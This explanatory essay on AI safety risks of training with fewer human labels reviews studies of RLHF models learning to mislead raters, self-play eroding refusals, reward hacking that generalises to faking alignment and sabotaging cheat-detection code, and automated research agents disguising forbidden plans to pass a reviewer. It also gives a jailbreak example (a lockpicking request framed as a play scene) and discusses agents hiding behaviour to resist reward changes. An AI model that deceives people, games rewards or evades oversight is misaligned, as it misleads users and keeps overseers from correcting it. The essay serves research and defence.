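Every human label gives a model information about what people want and what fools them. Training with fewer labels provides less of both, so it could make a model either safer or more dangerous.

### What raters reward

Raters can only reward an answer that seems good to them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an answer can seem good without being good. They trained now-obsolete 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

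The rewards imitated hurried human judgement. For reading, reward models trained on people's verdicts or preferences provided the rewards. For programming, a solution was rewarded if it passed the two simplest tests, because people checking code mostly wrote a few simple tests. After training, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

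| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, verdicts on the same task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became barely more correct. Their wrong programs were more tangled than before and could still pass every test the students wrote. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

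Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported serious flaws in the experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). During training, the program had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o estimated that about 87% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the policy could learn little except how to sound convincing.

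Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading experiments with the full stories, a newer Llama model and written reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The programming set-up had milder flaws, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect in that experiment.

Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers cut long inputs and that real raters have no time to check long documents either. The reading results are still poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where a developer would make sure the model could see the material. They are more relevant to work that raters cannot check, because the reward then depends on how convincing the answer is, whatever the developer intended.

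*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports similar results. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained only to change a listener's beliefs. Their misaligned behaviour increased substantially, because they earned the same reward whether they changed someone's mind with a sound argument or an invented statistic. The researchers then combined guidance on which strategies to use, a better starting model and a reward that also depended on the model's methods. This made the models better behaved and more persuasive, so they had not needed dishonesty to succeed.

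None of these studies compared more human feedback with less. They show the danger of one kind of reward. Removing human raters helps only if their replacement is harder to fool. A test suite can be too weak to catch errors, but persuasive writing won't change its result, whereas a model acting as a judge may be as easy to persuade as a person.

In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine model judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone might mislead them. Without a rubric, the judges picked the better answer between 36% and 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. With a rubric, they picked it 64% to 84% of the time. The comparisons were meant to expose these weaknesses, so the judges would probably do better on ordinary answers. But reinforcement learning tends to push a model toward whatever its judge overrates,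 so the hard cases matter more in training than their frequency suggests.

### Absolute Zero's "uh-oh moment"

People who rate a model's answers can also notice when it behaves strangely. In self-play, a model may write millions of words that nobody reads. Zhao and colleagues read some of what their Llama model wrote during Absolute Zero training. One passage alarmed them, and they called it the "uh-oh moment".

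At step 132, while planning a task for the solver, the model wrote that the Python function should be absurdly convoluted and hard for machine learning models to figure out. It wrote that the aim was to outsmart both "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

A boast about outsmarting everyone is a natural way to begin the kind of puzzle the model was asked to write, though it sounds sinister out of context. The proposer's instructions asked for a program that demands deep reasoning and described the task as an IQ test for a "test subject". The reward was also highest for tasks that the solver nearly always failed. The model did nothing harmful afterwards. Zhao and colleagues reported several worrying passages from the Llama model, but not how often they occurred or whether they became more common with training.

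Yu and colleagues quote the same passage as an example of an unsafe pattern of thought that self-play might amplify. This could happen because the reward depends only on the task and the answer, so any reasoning that accompanies a success becomes more likely. They make an argument about trustworthiness and propose remedies, but they ran no experiment to see whether such reasoning spreads.

### Does self-training wear safety away?

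Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether safety declined measurably after training. They gave the same harmful requests to the published Absolute Zero models and to the models those were trained from. The requests came from HarmBench, which has 400, SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000, and RedCode-Gen, which contains requests for malicious programs. Other models judged most of the answers.

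| Starting model | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Refusals, RedCode-Gen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

A fall of 4.5 points on a test of 400 requests could easily be chance, but the falls on SALAD-Bench could not, and every model got worse on every test. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training themselves and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps, even though the training tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful.

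The cause is less clear. These were base models, which had little safety training to lose. A base model may give a "safe" answer only because it rambles, and it will score worse once it learns to answer competently. The study also didn't compare these models with ones trained on problems that people selected, so the decline could come from reinforcement learning on code in general, or from any further training, rather than from who wrote the problems.

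Two other systems in the study started from models with more post-training. One was a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta trained as an assistant, and it became less safe after learning from generated planning tasks. The other was SEAgent, which operates a computer and sets itself harder tasks as it improves. Before self-training, it refused a request to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers on social media, but afterwards it began editing the video. The share of risky tasks in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

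A short round of safety training after self-play raised the 7-billion-parameter base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering about 70% of the loss. Developers normally do some safety training after other stages, so a drop of this size matters most for a system that keeps training itself after release with nobody checking it.

Shao and colleagues also found that an agent can become less safe without any training, through its memory of past work. In one simulation, a customer-service agent stored each conversation with the customer's rating. Between rounds 50 and 60, it refunded a customer who had made an unreasonable request, and the customer gave it a high rating. The agent concluded that refunds lead to high ratings, and its rate of unsafe decisions jumped. Human feedback caused this failure, and more ratings from happy customers would only have reinforced that conclusion.

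### When cheating spreads

A model that games a test suite produces bad code. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to cheat in this way can also change how the model behaves in other situations. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training whose tests it could pass by cheating.

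The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways it had not been rewarded for. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, or tried to undermine code meant to detect cheating. A plausible explanation is that people who cheat in human writing often do other bad things too, so learning to cheat made the model more likely to act like that kind of character in general.

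Ordinary RLHF on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three countermeasures worked better. The first was to prevent the cheating, for instance by closing the loopholes or penalising their use. The second was to make the safety training more varied, so that it covered more than chat. The third, and most surprising, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour mostly didn't appear, presumably because breaking a rule with permission isn't a sign of bad character.

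The researchers made cheating likely by supplying the documents and choosing vulnerable tasks, so the experiment does not measure how often this happens in normal training. It does show that replacing human ratings with a verifier can create a safety problem as well as avoid one. It also gives developers a reason to fix a weak test even when the bad code that passes it would be harmless.

### An attacker and a defender

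Self-play can also train a model to resist misuse. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a method called Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game. The attacker rewrites a request to try to get a harmful answer, the defender responds, and a separate model judges the exchange.

Suppose the attacker discovers that the defender will explain how to pick a lock when asked for the explanation as a scene in a play. The attacker wins with this trick until the defender learns to recognise it, and then the attacker has to find another. With a fixed list of attacks, the defender could memorise the list and stop improving. The method's designers prove that if the contest reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the defender will respond safely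 to every prompt.

The attacker produced more varied attacks than one trained against a fixed defender. The defender also resisted collections of known tricks better than one trained against a fixed attacker. Letting both sides plan in private made the attacks even more varied and reduced needless refusals.

"Safely" here means safely according to the judge. If the judge doesn't recognise a type of harm, the attacker earns no reward for eliciting it and the defender never learns to avoid it. Real training also may not reach the equilibrium in the proof. Because the two roles share a network, the method also trains the model to write attacks, much as prover-verifier games produce a sneaky prover alongside a helpful one.

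### AI agents as safety researchers

By August 2026, AI agents could design safety training themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and invented facts. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

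The score combined three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 0% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 27% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

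For all ten failures, the best method also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods needed few new human labels. Copying answers from a stronger model was against the rules, and 74% of the methods used text the target model had written.

The agents also outperformed 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven failures for which the researchers had submitted ideas. But the conditions favoured the agents, because each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results.

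In a trial closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 created safety training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The safety training used only about 2,400 examples. Anthropic's full safety training covers far more than these ten failures, so the result doesn't mean that 2,400 examples could replace it.

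All of this depends on good measures. When the agents worked to improve their score on a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past an automated reviewer. Agents that tried harder to avoid detection might have succeeded more often.

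Bowkis and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that automated alignment research is dangerous where people cannot judge the results, because errors will go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues accept this and limit their claims to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They add that some failures have no benchmark because the failures are new or were too rare in weaker models for anyone to build one. For deception and sycophancy, people had already done the difficult work of deciding what counted as a failure and writing tests to detect it.

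### Rewards from the world

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue for relying much less on human labels. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that AI systems will learn mainly by acting in the world over long periods. They write that when people judge a system's actions before seeing the consequences, the system is limited to ideas those people already appreciate. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measurable consequences instead. Zhao and colleagues present Absolute Zero as a step in this direction.

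If a user wants to get fitter, for example, the reward could combine heart rate, sleep and steps. For someone learning Spanish, it could be an exam result. A neural network would choose and weight these signals, and the user's occasional feedback would adjust the network. A little human feedback could then guide a lot of learning, as in semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton accept that such systems would bring new risks, partly because people would have fewer opportunities to intervene. But they think users could correct a badly chosen reward gradually, before it did much damage.

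Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, replied to Silver and Sutton in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that very capable AI could learn from experience in this way, so he finds the essay's treatment of safety alarmingly thin. He argues that Silver and Sutton describe where a reward could come from but not which reward would make an AI care about people.

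An agent rewarded for a student's exam results could help the student cheat. An agent rewarded for the user's satisfaction gains by flattering or manipulating the user, and a sufficiently capable one might gain by coercion. Correcting the reward gradually may not solve this. An agent that understands its situation can foresee that a new reward would work against its current aims, so it has a reason to hide its behaviour or prevent the change. Byrnes points out that people have innate drives that usually make them care about others, but nobody knows how to write a reward function that does the same.

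Evidence from current systems supports part of each position. Cursor noticed that its coding model was asking questions to avoid risky edits and fixed this by changing the reward, as Silver and Sutton would hope. The flattering model update that OpenAI had to withdraw in April 2025 fits Byrnes's account better, because many users liked the flattery and their ratings could not correct it. Both companies could change their models as soon as they recognised the fault. Byrnes worries more about an agent that would try to prevent such changes, and neither case tests that.
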